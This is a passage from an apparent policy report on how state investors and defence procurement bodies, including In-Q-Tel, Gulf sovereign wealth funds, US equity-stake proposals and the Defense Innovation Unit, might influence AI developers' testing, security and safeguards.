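In-Q-Tel's slides describe it as a non-controlling investor with a board observer and information rights (IQT, 2024). Its stake gives it no power to delay a release or replace a chief executive who cuts testing. The stake is usually a warrant (IQT, *Who We Are*), which is a right to buy shares later at a set price and normally carries no vote until the holder uses it.

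At a small AI company, a board observer might hear about a security breach or a plan to drop a safeguard months before any customer did. An In-Q-Tel director told an interviewer in 2004 that a mere customer is "often the last to know anything is going wrong". The observer could press the company to fix the problem or warn the agencies, which might stop buying.

Observers also have reasons to play down bad news. In a job notice published by NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, In-Q-Tel asks observers to protect its interests and to act within In-Q-Tel as the companies' "primary champion". Their attention is also limited. IQT's *our mission* reports a presence in more than 300 boardrooms, while Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) puts the whole staff at about 180.

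Information rights could cover test results and reports of security incidents, but In-Q-Tel's public descriptions don't list the documents it gets. Rights that cover only accounts and budgets would show how much a company spends on security but very little about whether the security works.

The work program probably matters most for safety, because it ties payment to a requirement. A contract for an AI product could strengthen reliability by setting a maximum error rate, or security by requiring the company to keep its model weights on an approved server. It could also weaken a built-in safeguard by requiring the company to remove a refusal that interferes with an analyst's work.

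The CIA separately vets the people who work at a company and must approve each deal before In-Q-Tel can close it. A company's eligibility for investment therefore depends partly on one aspect of its security, the risk from insiders.

### The investment record

In-Q-Tel has helped launch more than 800 companies, by German's count. He estimates from its tax filings that it has invested at least $1.8 billion, or a little over $2 million per company. The firm would not discuss the figures with him, and it keeps some of its investments secret. It has a stake in 32 of the companies on a 2025 list of 100 fast-growing defence start-ups, far more than any other fund.

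In-Q-Tel's board judges it mainly by adoptions, when an agency buys a product or uses it in operations. Staff told the AFCEA International audience that more than 70% of work programs reach a trial with the agency. They gave the adoption rate as both "over half" and 40% to 50%, but also mentioned over 500 adoptions from about 800 investments, which would be more than 60%. Perhaps that last figure is higher because a product that several agencies adopt counts more than once.

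In-Q-Tel also says each dollar it invests attracts about $40 of private money. At $100 million a year, that would be $4 billion, roughly what investors put into the whole defence-technology sector in 2021. Much of it must therefore go to companies with large civilian markets, which would have raised money anyway. In-Q-Tel always invests alongside venture capital funds, so the ratio depends on which funds those are at least as much as on In-Q-Tel's influence.

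The effect seems real for the smallest companies. Bounce Imaging, which makes a camera that police and soldiers can throw into a room, was doing about $1 million of business a year before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. Its chief executive told German that it then began working with the Defense Department, tripled its staff and expected $15 million in 2025. Even the cheapest work program, at $500,000, would have equaled about half the company's annual sales before the investment. A developer in that position would think hard before rejecting a customer's terms.

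Palantir and Anduril are In-Q-Tel's best-known successes. Palantir became a large supplier of data analysis to the military and intelligence agencies and was worth about $250 billion in mid-2025. Anduril, in which In-Q-Tel was an early investor, makes autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion for Lattice, software that connects sensors and weapons, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril designed Lattice to shorten the time between detecting a target and deciding whether to engage it, which has drawn the company into the debate about human control of weapons. There is no public evidence that In-Q-Tel influenced that design.

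When In-Q-Tel staff explained their approach to AI in the AFCEA International session, they gave two examples of possible work programs, both involving suppliers of computing equipment. Oxide makes cloud-style servers for a customer's own data centre, and Armada makes modular data centres for remote places. No public record cited by German, Axios or In-Q-Tel's own pages shows an investment in a frontier developer, though some of its investments are secret. Such a stake would give In-Q-Tel very little influence, because its usual maximum of $3 million would buy about 0.0003% of Anthropic at the valuation in the company's November filing. A government that wants to be a significant shareholder in a frontier developer needs something closer to a sovereign wealth fund.

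In-Q-Tel's share of defence-technology investment has also shrunk. Axios, citing the data firm PitchBook, counted 290 defence-technology deals worldwide in 2025, worth nearly $9.5 billion. The average deal was about $33 million, 11 times In-Q-Tel's usual maximum. Tech Times, citing another data firm, Crunchbase, reported $9.6 billion for 2025 and $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026. Even without the $5 billion that Anduril raised in a single round, the five-month figure matches the total for all of 2025. In-Q-Tel's $100 million a year equals about 1% of the 2025 total and about 0.3% of a full year at the 2026 pace.

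A start-up that dislikes In-Q-Tel's terms can therefore find money elsewhere more easily than it could in 2020, when the sector raised $1.6 billion. In-Q-Tel can still offer introductions to secretive customers and a technical review that other investors respect. It has responded to the boom by making fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomous systems. Bowsher told Axios in May 2026 that In-Q-Tel fully supported the administration's theme, which was to "get tech on-mission faster".

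### The October 2026 agreement

In October 2026 the Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel. The press release, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), covers six fields, including applied AI, hypersonic weapons and biomanufacturing. In-Q-Tel will look for companies and examine their technology. The Pentagon will find military sponsors for the products that pass and a way to bring them into service.

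Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge, set a benchmark for the programme's first 12 months of "moving validated commercial prototypes out of the lab" and into field evaluations with combatant commands. The release gives no deadline for individual prototypes. A product could also meet the benchmark by entering a field evaluation and then fail that evaluation.

The 2026 agreement has narrower precedents. In April 2015 the Pentagon announced a pilot with In-Q-Tel for cybersecurity start-ups (Fortune, 2015), and officials said that much of it would be classified (Inside Defense). The U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* describes a similar agreement for one Army research centre. IQT now also lists the Army, the Navy and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons as new partners.

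The release does not define "validated" or explain what In-Q-Tel's technical review will check, but the conference talk gives a better idea. Before a deal, In-Q-Tel writes a 20-to-30-page report on the company's competitors, technology, finances and security. It assesses whether the product can do what the agency needs and whether the company will survive long enough to deliver it. For the security part, it looks for staff, investors or flaws that might compromise the technology.

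This covers some reliability and security work. In-Q-Tel's published descriptions don't mention testing a model for dangerous abilities, checking how well its safeguards resist attack or reviewing restrictions on its use. The CIA's *Technology Collaboration* page likewise describes the firm's job as finding and assessing start-ups that meet the agency's technology needs. None of the published terms of the October agreement concern safety. The contracts may contain safety terms, especially for weapons, but neither the Pentagon nor In-Q-Tel has announced any.

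### An informed customer in a hurry

The case that In-Q-Tel makes products safer rests on its expertise and early access. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had spent two or three months asking him questions that no commercial customer had asked. Captain Andy Gibbons, a Navy purchasing adviser, thought In-Q-Tel's vetting was more thorough than the government's, though he also called himself the firm's "pitch man".

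Some products became more reliable as a result. Altaeros makes self-flying communications balloons, and one tore apart during a demonstration for In-Q-Tel and a government customer. The customer suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked. An ordinary buyer might have walked away, and Altaeros might have taken much longer to find the fabric. In-Q-Tel prefers companies with commercial markets, so other customers can benefit from such improvements too.

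Although In-Q-Tel emphasizes speed, it also accepts failure. Its staff said that the firm would not be taking enough risk if agencies adopted every product, and that an agency benefits from learning that a product doesn't suit it. In-Q-Tel therefore has less reason to hide a bad test than an investor that needed every sale would have.

But the same process can move quickly. In January 2024, In-Q-Tel arranged a work program with ANELLO Photonics, which makes a small gyroscope for navigating without GPS. The Navy received the final version that November, tested it in Bahrain and used it in operations three days later. Such a short test may be reasonable for a gyroscope, because testers can check its readings against a known position. They would learn much less in a few days about a language model that fails rarely, or only when an attacker finds the right wording.

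Judging the firm by adoptions creates the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. Users deciding whether to adopt a product will notice if it breaks or is hard to use, so the measure rewards the reliability they can see. They are less likely to notice a weak safeguard, and they may prefer a product without one. Long-term maintenance can also suffer. Gibbons worried about what would happen after one, two or three years to equipment that reached the fleet this way without a Navy office to look after it. For AI software, a similar lack of maintenance could leave known security flaws unrepaired.

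In-Q-Tel probably improves the reliability of the products it adapts, and it gives start-ups a reason to take insider threats seriously. The evidence for this comes mostly from the firm and people who like working with it, and nearly all of it concerns hardware. There is no evidence that In-Q-Tel strengthens built-in safeguards or restrictions on use, and its customers have an interest in weaker ones.

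### Scrutiny and secrecy

Outside reviewers have seldom examined In-Q-Tel. In 2001, when the firm was only two years old, an independent panel concluded that In-Q-Tel's potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk. The panel recommended a full assessment before the first charter ended in July 2004, but Reinert writes that the CIA renewed the charter without one and that no independent study had fully assessed the firm by 2013. He thought the risks outweighed the benefits, partly because government purchases of shares in private companies raise ethical problems.

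In 2016 the Wall Street Journal investigated financial ties between In-Q-Tel's board members and companies the firm had backed. German, summarizing the press coverage, writes that board members had such ties "in a few cases". These ties matter because other investors treat In-Q-Tel's backing as a sign of quality. A board member with an interest in a company could gain from a favourable review, even one that overlooked a safety problem.

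Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who led In-Q-Tel's creation, defended the chief executive's $2 million salary to German. She said that the head of the defence company Northrop Grumman earned far more and that reporters ignored what In-Q-Tel had made possible. She did not address the question of board ties in her reply to the critics.

In-Q-Tel's employees have had a financial interest too. Reinert, citing a 2005 report, describes a compulsory scheme that put 20% to 40% of an employee's pay into a fund, which invested one dollar for every three from In-Q-Tel. This gave staff a reason to choose companies carefully. It also meant they could lose money if they reported a problem that lowered a company's value.

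The contracts and review reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether In-Q-Tel has ever required a safeguard, asked a company to remove one or rejected a deal because a product was unsafe. Each year In-Q-Tel studies about 130 companies closely and makes only about 70 investments. The companies it studied but did not back would make a fairly good comparison group. An auditor with access to its files could check whether their security and testing developed differently over the next few years from those of the companies it backed.

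## State investment funds as shareholders in AI developers

A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings, can spend a thousand times as much on a deal as In-Q-Tel does. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own shares in leading American developers, while Chinese cities, France and Britain put public money into AI companies at home. No published deal gives any of these states a say over safety. Any influence they have probably comes from being potential sources of further funding, data centre hosts or regulators.

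### Gulf funds in American developers

Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX. The AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX has backed three competing developers. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists the funding rounds MGX joined in the first half of 2026: $20 billion at xAI in January, $30 billion at Anthropic in February, $122 billion at OpenAI in March and $65 billion at Anthropic in May. These amounts are totals from all investors.

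MGX has not published the size of its own stake in any of them. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put the planned investment at hundreds of millions of dollars. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that after Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, MGX said it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake. The stake was worth that gain plus whatever MGX paid, so if Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion, MGX owned at least 2% of it.

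The February purchase explains little of this gain. A billion dollars invested at that round's $380 billion valuation would have gained about $1.6 billion by the time the company was worth $1 trillion. MGX must have spent much more in other rounds or own shares that were bought cheaply. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) mentions a 2024 investment by Mubadala, which bought its shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so Anthropic received no money from the sale.

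The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Gulf sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. QIA invested again in February and May 2026, according to Zawya. Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor in the February round but did not disclose how much it invested or the size of its stake. Singapore's two state investment companies, GIC and Temasek, also invested in the May round, which GIC helped lead (GIC, 2026).

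### Amodei's memo

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of policy to staff in a message that WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* made public. His main reason was that he thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He would have preferred that no AI company take it, but Anthropic's competitors were already doing so. He wanted a purely financial investment and still opposed building large training clusters in the region, because authoritarian governments could use control of them for military or political advantage.

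Amodei conceded that Gulf investments in Anthropic would probably enrich "dictators". He called this "a real downside" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. He also acknowledged that the prospect of money in later rounds would give Gulf governments some soft power over the company. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and refusing any conditions investors requested.

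Critics mostly objected to the inconsistency. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as another case of an AI company dropping its ethics to pay for infrastructure, and noted that Anthropic had once refused Saudi money on national security grounds. A year later, Biddle (2026) complained in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that Anthropic's new policy paper on keeping ahead of authoritarian governments did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company.

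These are reasonable complaints about candour and who profits, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic's models became less safe. The soft power that Amodei described is more relevant to safety practice, because a developer that expects to need a fund's money next year has a reason to please it now, even if the fund has no votes. In the model of the developer's choice, future investment works like the government business G, and its effect depends on what the fund wants. A Gulf government might want data centres in its own country, which could weaken security, or permission to use a model for surveillance, which would weaken restrictions on use. It has no obvious reason to oppose testing, except that, like any investor, it may want products released sooner.

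This pressure is weaker when the developer can easily find money elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can turn down a few billion dollars from one fund. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash, and expects it to need more. Revenue will pay for part of that, and a listed company can sell shares to the public. Anthropic probably depends less on Gulf investors now than Amodei feared in 2025, though a fall in AI share prices could quickly change that.

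### Votes, board seats and information

The shares themselves give the Gulf funds very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves 50.1% of the general vote for the founders, so owning 2% of the other shares would give MGX only about 1% of that vote, even if all of them carried votes. MGX would also have no vote on the directors the company's trust elects. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but MGX belongs to neither group. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

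American law discourages foreign funds from seeking more than a passive stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a part in important decisions about the technology. A passive fund avoids much of this scrutiny. This helps security because fewer people who answer to a foreign government see how the models work, but it also means the fund does not get the reports and observer seat that In-Q-Tel negotiates. The fund is therefore unlikely to hear about poor testing before the public does.

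A small stake can give a state investor power over a company if the deal provides for it. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and, Reuters reported, gained the right to appoint a director. ByteDance owns TikTok and also trains the Doubao models. A state-appointed director could press for stronger filters, but these would most likely target political speech, which few people outside the Chinese government would consider a safety problem.

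### Chinese, French and British funds

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, raised money from several local governments in 2025. In March, investors including city funds from Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million). A state-owned group from Zhuhai added 500 million yuan, and Chengdu's high-tech zone added 300 million. Two Shanghai state investors contributed 1 billion yuan in July. Zhipu was worth about 24 billion yuan before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so each billion bought roughly 4% of the company. If the cities had negotiated special rights, the exchange's rules should have ended most of them at the listing.

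Cities generally invest in such companies to attract jobs and offices, which has little to do with safety. The timing doesn't suggest an effect on testing either, since Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, before any of these four investments. The central government can control safeguards without owning shares, because its rules have required public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and follow official content limits since August 2023. The central government also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, which could combine money with regulatory power that cities lack.

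France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has been a shareholder in the Paris developer Mistral since its first funding round, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Bpifrance also invested in the rounds of June 2024, which raised €600 million, and September 2025, which raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Neither Bpifrance nor Mistral has published how much the bank invested, what share it holds, or any special rights it has. The chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of the 2025 round for about 11% of the company and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. A state that wanted a voice in safety decisions could presumably have negotiated a similar seat for a similar investment.

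Britain invests on a smaller scale. The government allocated up to £500 million to its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and its National Security Strategic Investment Fund has bought minority stakes in security-related technology companies since 2018. Neither has announced a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. The unit's whole allocation would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic, so both funds are more likely to influence start-ups, as In-Q-Tel does. A start-up might accept a testing condition in return for £5 million, but neither fund has published such a condition.

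### Where the computing capacity goes

A state can also ask a developer to put computers on its territory. In May 2025, OpenAI, G42 and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 co-founded MGX, so the same group of state-linked companies owns part of OpenAI and would host some of its computing. Neither side has said that MGX's investment depended on the project, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want more capacity.

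Running a model in a foreign data centre affects security most directly. The developer has to load the model's weights onto the centre's machines. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips need them decrypted to run the model, and the host government has authority over the building, the staff and the power supply. A foreign site therefore gives thieves another place to attack, unless the developer spends more on protection.

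The US government set the best-known security conditions on Gulf data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy advanced American chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. It could impose these requirements because the buyers needed an export licence. If such conditions are strict enough, a Gulf data centre might be more secure than an ordinary commercial one, though outsiders cannot check this.

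In France, MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity through a joint venture called Campus AI, and Varghese reports that Mistral will get priority access. The venture could give Bpifrance more influence over Mistral than its shares do, since a developer can ignore a small shareholder more easily than a delay in its computing supply. The extra capacity could also leave more computing power for testing, if Mistral doesn't use all of it to train larger models.

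### American proposals and the Intel deal

The US government has discussed owning shares in frontier developers, but public reports describe only talks and proposals. In June 2026 Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that under one plan OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic was staying out. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed his own national wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Stan (2026) found no clear legal mechanism for either plan in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

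A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described an idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that every leading developer should give the US government 5% of its equity. At a valuation of $850 billion, OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.5 billion.

A 5% or 50% stake would not automatically give a government control. Under Anthropic's current rules, a government with half of the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote, unless it also obtained special voting rights.

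In August 2025, the chipmaker Intel announced that the U.S. government would buy about 10% of the company, paying $8.9 billion for new shares with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. The government got no board seat or information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A public shareholder in a frontier AI developer on the same terms would have no right to see test results and could not vote against a director who had cut the safety budget.

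The government's deal with Intel included a warrant to buy up to another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business within five years. If the market price is above $20, giving up that majority would cost the other shareholders money. A government could attach the same kind of penalty to a safety practice. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion gave the government the right to buy 5% of the company at half price if it stopped outside testing before release. Exercising that right would transfer roughly $25 billion from the other shareholders, which is a strong reason to continue testing. The contract would have to define "outside testing" carefully, or the developer could avoid the penalty with a token test.

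### When the owner is also the regulator

Critics of the 5% proposal worry about a conflict of interest, which Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A government that owns shares loses money when its own rules lower their price. If a mandatory testing period cut the value of an $850 billion company by 2%, or $17 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $850 million.

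This conflict is real but easy to exaggerate. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% stake would add a claim to only about 4% more of pre-tax profit. If a financial interest in profits were enough to stop a government from regulating, tax would have done so already. Shares differ from tax mainly because their price is public every day and officials can claim credit when it rises. A stake in one company also gives the government a reason to favour that company over its competitors. Altman's version, with equal percentages from all the leading developers, would reduce that favouritism, but the government would still have an interest in resisting any rule that hurt the whole group and in protecting the group from newcomers.

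Ownership might also make a government more careful. Ministers would find it harder to blame a developer for an accident if the state owned part of the company, so they might demand better testing. For this to work, the government would need the kind of information rights the US government gave up at Intel.

In November 2023, five months after Bpifrance first invested in Mistral, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the European Union's AI Act should govern general-purpose models through codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral had also lobbied for lighter rules. Bpifrance's stake was probably too small to explain the French position, since the entire funding round was only €105 million. A simpler explanation is that the government both invested and opposed binding rules because it wanted a successful French AI company. The final act included binding duties for general-purpose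 models, so the French effort only partly succeeded.

In Britain, the same department is responsible for the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute cannot block a release, so its influence comes mainly from its reputation for honest results. An unfavourable report on a company the unit had invested in would be a good test of the institute's independence.

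### Looking for a safety condition

The NATO Innovation Fund seems to be the state-backed fund most likely to have safety conditions, but it has not published an investment contract that binds a company to NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. It has also not announced a stake in a frontier developer. Twenty-four allied governments have committed more than €1 billion to the fund. NATO adopted the six principles in 2021 as political commitments by governments about their own use of AI. They include reliability and "governability", which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. If investment contracts required companies to follow the principles, they would strengthen testing and built-in safeguards.

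The nearest thing to a safety term in the Gulf deals is a statement from MGX, quoted by Varghese, that the May 2026 round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" at Anthropic, along with more computing capacity. The statement sets no amount or deadline, and a company can spend an investor's money on safety research while moving its own money to something else.

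The absence of published safety terms is only limited evidence that state funds have not asked for any, because most investment agreements are private. Companies must describe share classes and major contracts in stock-market filings, but a fund can also make requests in a side letter or by phone. The public record supports a fairly strong conclusion about formal votes at Anthropic and a much weaker one about private promises at OpenAI, xAI, Mistral or Zhipu. It contains no evidence that a state shareholder has asked a developer to weaken its testing or safeguards.

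Delaware's government obtained a published safety term from OpenAI without owning shares in it. OpenAI needed the state attorney general's approval to reorganize its business in October 2025. Her conditions gave a safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the power to stop a model's release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

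## The Defense Innovation Unit and fast-track contracts

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, deals with many of the same young companies as In-Q-Tel, but it pays for prototypes instead of shares and aims to sign contracts within three months. As a customer, DIU can refuse to pay for a product that fails a test, while a shareholder has to negotiate for a say in how the company tests it.

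The Pentagon set up the Unit in April 2015, with headquarters in Mountain View, California. New technology increasingly came from commercial companies, many of which found the military too slow and demanding as a customer. In 2016 the Unit introduced a faster way of buying, which GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes in detail.

### From a problem to a production contract

A purchase begins when part of the military brings the Unit a problem. Staff check that there is a commercial market for a solution, then publish a broadly worded problem statement. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides. The Unit invites the most promising ones to pitch, asks those that do well for full proposals, and negotiates an "other transaction" agreement with one or more of them.

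Cyber Threat Telemetry, a project for U.S. Cyber Command, went through every stage. The command wanted to use commercial data to learn more about hostile activity on networks. When the Unit awarded the project in 2021, it documented that the command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and the work that followed. Work on the four prototypes ended by early 2023 and cost $3.4 million. By September 2024, three of them had led to production awards.

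The command did not have to hold a second competition, because the Pentagon can give a production contract directly to a company whose prototype it chose competitively and judged successful. The definition of success is therefore probably the best place in the process for a safety requirement. If a company had to stay below a maximum error rate or withstand a team of hired attackers to get a production contract, it would have a strong reason to do the safety work. If success only means that users liked the demonstration, a company can reach production with untested safeguards.

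Production also accounts for most of the money. The Unit reported a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion for the projects that reached production, compared with about $1.7 billion committed to all its prototypes.

### Speed and spending

The Unit aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal and to finish the prototype in 12 to 24 months. GAO found that 85% of the awards from fiscal years 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days, averaging about 172. Officials kept the 60-to-90-day target but described it as an ideal they did not expect to reach soon.

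In those eight years the Unit made 450 prototype awards, averaging about $3.8 million each. Other parts of the military paid more than 90% of the cost. The Unit's own funding, including that of two smaller offices it absorbed, rose from $87 million in fiscal year 2022 to $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. Most of the 2024 increase was $589 million that the Unit had not requested, for bringing products into service.

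The Unit says that 51% of its projects with at least one finished prototype reached production. That figure represents 62 agreements, only 14% of the 450 it had signed, although some of the others were unfinished or competing on the same project. Neither percentage is a good measure of quality. Officials told GAO that a prototype can work well and still not reach production because the military office that wants it can't find long-term funding.

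### Rules that fall away and checks that remain

In other transaction agreements, the contracting officer chooses which protective terms to include, as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) points out. The company usually doesn't need to set up a special accounting system for government work, and officials get less information about its costs.

Fast-track contracts can omit standard security clauses along with the accounting rules. An officer who wants a supplier to meet the CMMC cybersecurity standard, for example, has to write that in. A careful officer could also add requirements that no standard contract contains, such as a right to inspect test results. The safety terms therefore depend heavily on the negotiating officer's skill and priorities.

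Several checks do not depend on the type of contract:

- An official has to approve the security of new software before it runs on a military network. The Pentagon calls this an authority to operate.
- Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.
- The military customer tries the prototype before deciding whether to buy more.
- Larger agreements need a higher-level review inside the Pentagon before anyone signs them.

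The last of these checks has mostly worked. In 2019, GAO reported that officers had followed their review policies in nine of the 11 prototype agreements it examined. In one of the two exceptions, a $10 million Army agreement, the director who would typically have been the reviewer was also the contracting officer. Officials later reviewed both agreements and found no problems with them.

The other checks have become easier to avoid. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy listed security approvals, testing and contracting procedures among the "blockers" to faster adoption, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, objects that this turns oversight from a baseline into something officials can bargain away. Waivers can be reasonable, since some approvals duplicate each other, but a company that expects a test to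 be waived has less reason to prepare for it.

DefenseScoop (2022) reported that consortia, which are groups of companies and universities, received $24 billion through these agreements between fiscal years 2019 and 2021. In 2025 the Pentagon made these agreements the default way to buy software, though GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* found that offices responded unevenly over the next two quarters. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers were also of this type.

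Many fast-track prototypes move to a standard contract when production begins, partly because it gives officials more control over costs. According to Executive Gov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness*, the Pentagon has no process for recording that move, so it can't reliably count how many of these prototypes became products in regular use. Without that count, it can't tell whether they fail more often than products it bought the ordinary way.

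### Evidence from Air Force awards

The best evidence on whether small military awards change what companies do comes from a different programme, the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses, which Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied in *Opening up Military Innovation*. In "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force asks for something very specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which a company can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need. The Unit's broad problem statements fall somewhere between the two.

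Companies that win awards are usually better than those that lose, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of winning. The study therefore compared companies near the cut-off for winning. Three evaluators score each application independently, and the budget determines how many of the top-ranked companies win. The last winner and the first loser are likely to be very similar, so a sharp difference in later success at the cut-off is probably due to the award. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before.

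The core of the statistical model is:

Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × (Award × Open) + controls

Y is 1 if the company later achieves a given outcome, such as winning a defence contract, and 0 if it doesn't. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 for Open competitions. The controls include the company's rank on either side of the cut-off and the competition it entered. Winning a Conventional award changes the chance of the outcome by β₁, and winning an Open award changes it by β₁ + β₂.

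An Open award raised a company's chance of winning a defence contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points. Conventional awards had an estimated effect of −8.6 points, which was not statistically different from zero, so the two estimates differed by 20 points. Open awards also raised the chance of venture capital investment by about 12 points and the chance of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to make companies more likely to win further awards from the same programme, though that estimate was only weakly significant.

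The range of uncertainty around the contract estimate is wide, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about its exact size. The direction looks more secure. Open competitions attracted younger companies, which might have explained the difference, but the researchers also looked at 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one. Among these, an Open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after they controlled for company age, size and technology. (One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force and another was an unpaid government employee during the study, although the cut-off design leaves little room for favouritism.)

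An initial Open award is only about $50,000, a third of the Conventional amount, so the cash can hardly explain the results. Howell and colleagues think the award helps a company find a military customer, and that investors then put money in because the company might win much larger contracts. In the model of the developer's choice, the award increases the G that a company expects. If the prospect of larger contracts can lead a small company to invest more in research, it could presumably also lead one to invest in testing, provided the military customer asks for it.

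The study did not measure whether this happens. Its outcomes were contracts, investment, patents and repeat awards, none of which measures safety. A later defence contract is weak evidence of reliability, because somebody thought the product was good enough to buy, but it is not evidence of built-in safeguards or protection against theft. The contract may also be for a different technology. The results come from small companies, and $50,000 would make no difference to a frontier developer.

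Researchers could use the same cut-off to study safety. They could compare companies just above and below it by the number of security flaws outsiders later found in their products, or by their CMMC assessment results. They would have to adjust for sales, because a company with more customers attracts more attackers and more scrutiny.

An open competition may be worse for safety than a request for a particular product, because an agency that invites any idea may have to rely on whatever level of safety the company offers. The agency can avoid this by setting a safety test while leaving the design open, as the GSA did for steering columns. For an AI system, the problem statement could set a maximum rate of missed detections without specifying the model.

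### The Responsible AI Guidelines

The Unit has tried to build safety questions into its own contracts. In November 2021 it published its Responsible AI Guidelines, written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The guidelines turn the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 into worksheets that the company, the military customer and the Unit's programme manager complete at three stages.

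During planning, the team defines the task, chooses a measure of success and considers whom the system might harm and how. During development, the company explains how it will check the system's output, reduce errors and prevent anyone from manipulating the data. At deployment, the team checks that the system still works on current data and decides who will monitor it. Most of this is testing and reliability work, with some security. Nothing in the worksheets calls for the company to restrict what the military does with the product.

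The Unit says in Currier (2021), *Defense Innovation Unit; Responsible AI Guidelines*, that it tried the guidelines on projects in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* mentions two case studies, one in healthcare that involved Google and one on countering foreign influence campaigns. These systems were built for fairly narrow tasks. The worksheets would be harder to complete for a general-purpose chatbot, because the first step is to define the task.

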